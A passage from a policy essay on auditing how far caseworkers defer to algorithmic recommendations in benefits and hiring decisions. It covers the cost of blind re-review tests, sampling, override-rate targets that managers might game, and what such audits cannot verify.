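Most teams need three to five hours to write a UK transparency record once they have the information, according to the guidance. Measuring the software's influence takes longer. The benefits office could give caseworkers 200 files that the software recommended denying, mixed with 200 others so that they can't guess the recommendation. At 20 minutes per file, the test would take about 133 hours. Deciding all 10,000 of the year's applications at that pace takes about 3,333 hours, so a yearly test would add 4 percent to the work. That is a real burden for an office with a backlog, though it could run the test every third year.

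Sampling can also limit the work an inspection requires. UnitedHealth objected that naming everyone involved in ending patients' coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees. The court considered that number but still ruled that naming only the staff in the plaintiffs' own cases was insufficient. An auditor could avoid both extremes by picking patients at random and asking who handled their files.

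These requirements are hardest to justify for small organizations. An employer that fills ten jobs a year can't calculate a meaningful override rate, and a blind test would have too few cases to be informative. Such an employer should still have to keep its logs and explain individual decisions, and its AI supplier should report combined figures for all its small customers.

Some public bodies would have to start by finding out what their systems do. The Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) found that Dutch government organizations lacked knowledge of their algorithms and control over them. That makes disclosure more work, but an organization that can't describe a system it uses on people has a problem whether or not it has to list that system in a register.

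### Overrides made to meet a target

Once an organization publishes its override rate, managers may want a higher one. Suppose the benefits office decides that 100 overrides out of 2,000 recommended denials looks bad and tells staff to aim for 200. Staff could meet the target by approving another 100 applicants more or less at random. The software's measured influence would then fall from 40 percentage points to 35, even though staff were reviewing the files no more carefully than before.

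An auditor can detect this by having other caseworkers decide the overridden files without seeing the recommendation. In the earlier test, caseworkers who couldn't see it would have approved about 900 of the 2,000 applicants. If the first 100 overrides were all among those 900, blind reviewers would approve only about 42 percent of applicants picked at random from the rest, but they should agree with genuine overrides far more often.

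Treating override frequency as a performance indicator, as the EDPS suggests, is therefore risky if managers set a target for it. A high rate may also mean the software is bad, and the EDPS warns against deploying a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly. Organizations should report and explain the rate, and no one's pay should depend on it.

### What would remain unverifiable

Even an ideal set of records can't show what a caseworker was thinking. A long review time and a detailed note could come from careful judgment, or from a distracted employee who accepted the recommendation and wrote the reasons afterward.

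Measures of influence also describe groups of decisions rather than individual ones. The blind re-review suggested that about 800 of the office's 1,900 denials depended on the software's recommendation, but it can't identify them all. Someone who was denied could learn that the software probably mattered in about four out of ten denials, yet never learn whether it mattered in theirs. They would still need an appeal that includes a new review of their file.

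Managers can pressure staff to follow the software without leaving a record, for example by remarking that a colleague "overrides a lot." Staff may not repeat such a remark to an auditor who reports to their employer. Confidential interviews would help, though testimony from unnamed witnesses is hard to weigh. In an office where everyone has used the software for ten years, it may have shaped everyone's judgment, in which case no test could show how staff would have decided without it.

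The hardest systems to check are those nobody has mentioned. Auditors can look for undisclosed products in purchasing records, but a formula that an employee typed into a spreadsheet has no contract or supplier. Auditors probably won't find the formula unless someone in the office tells them about it.
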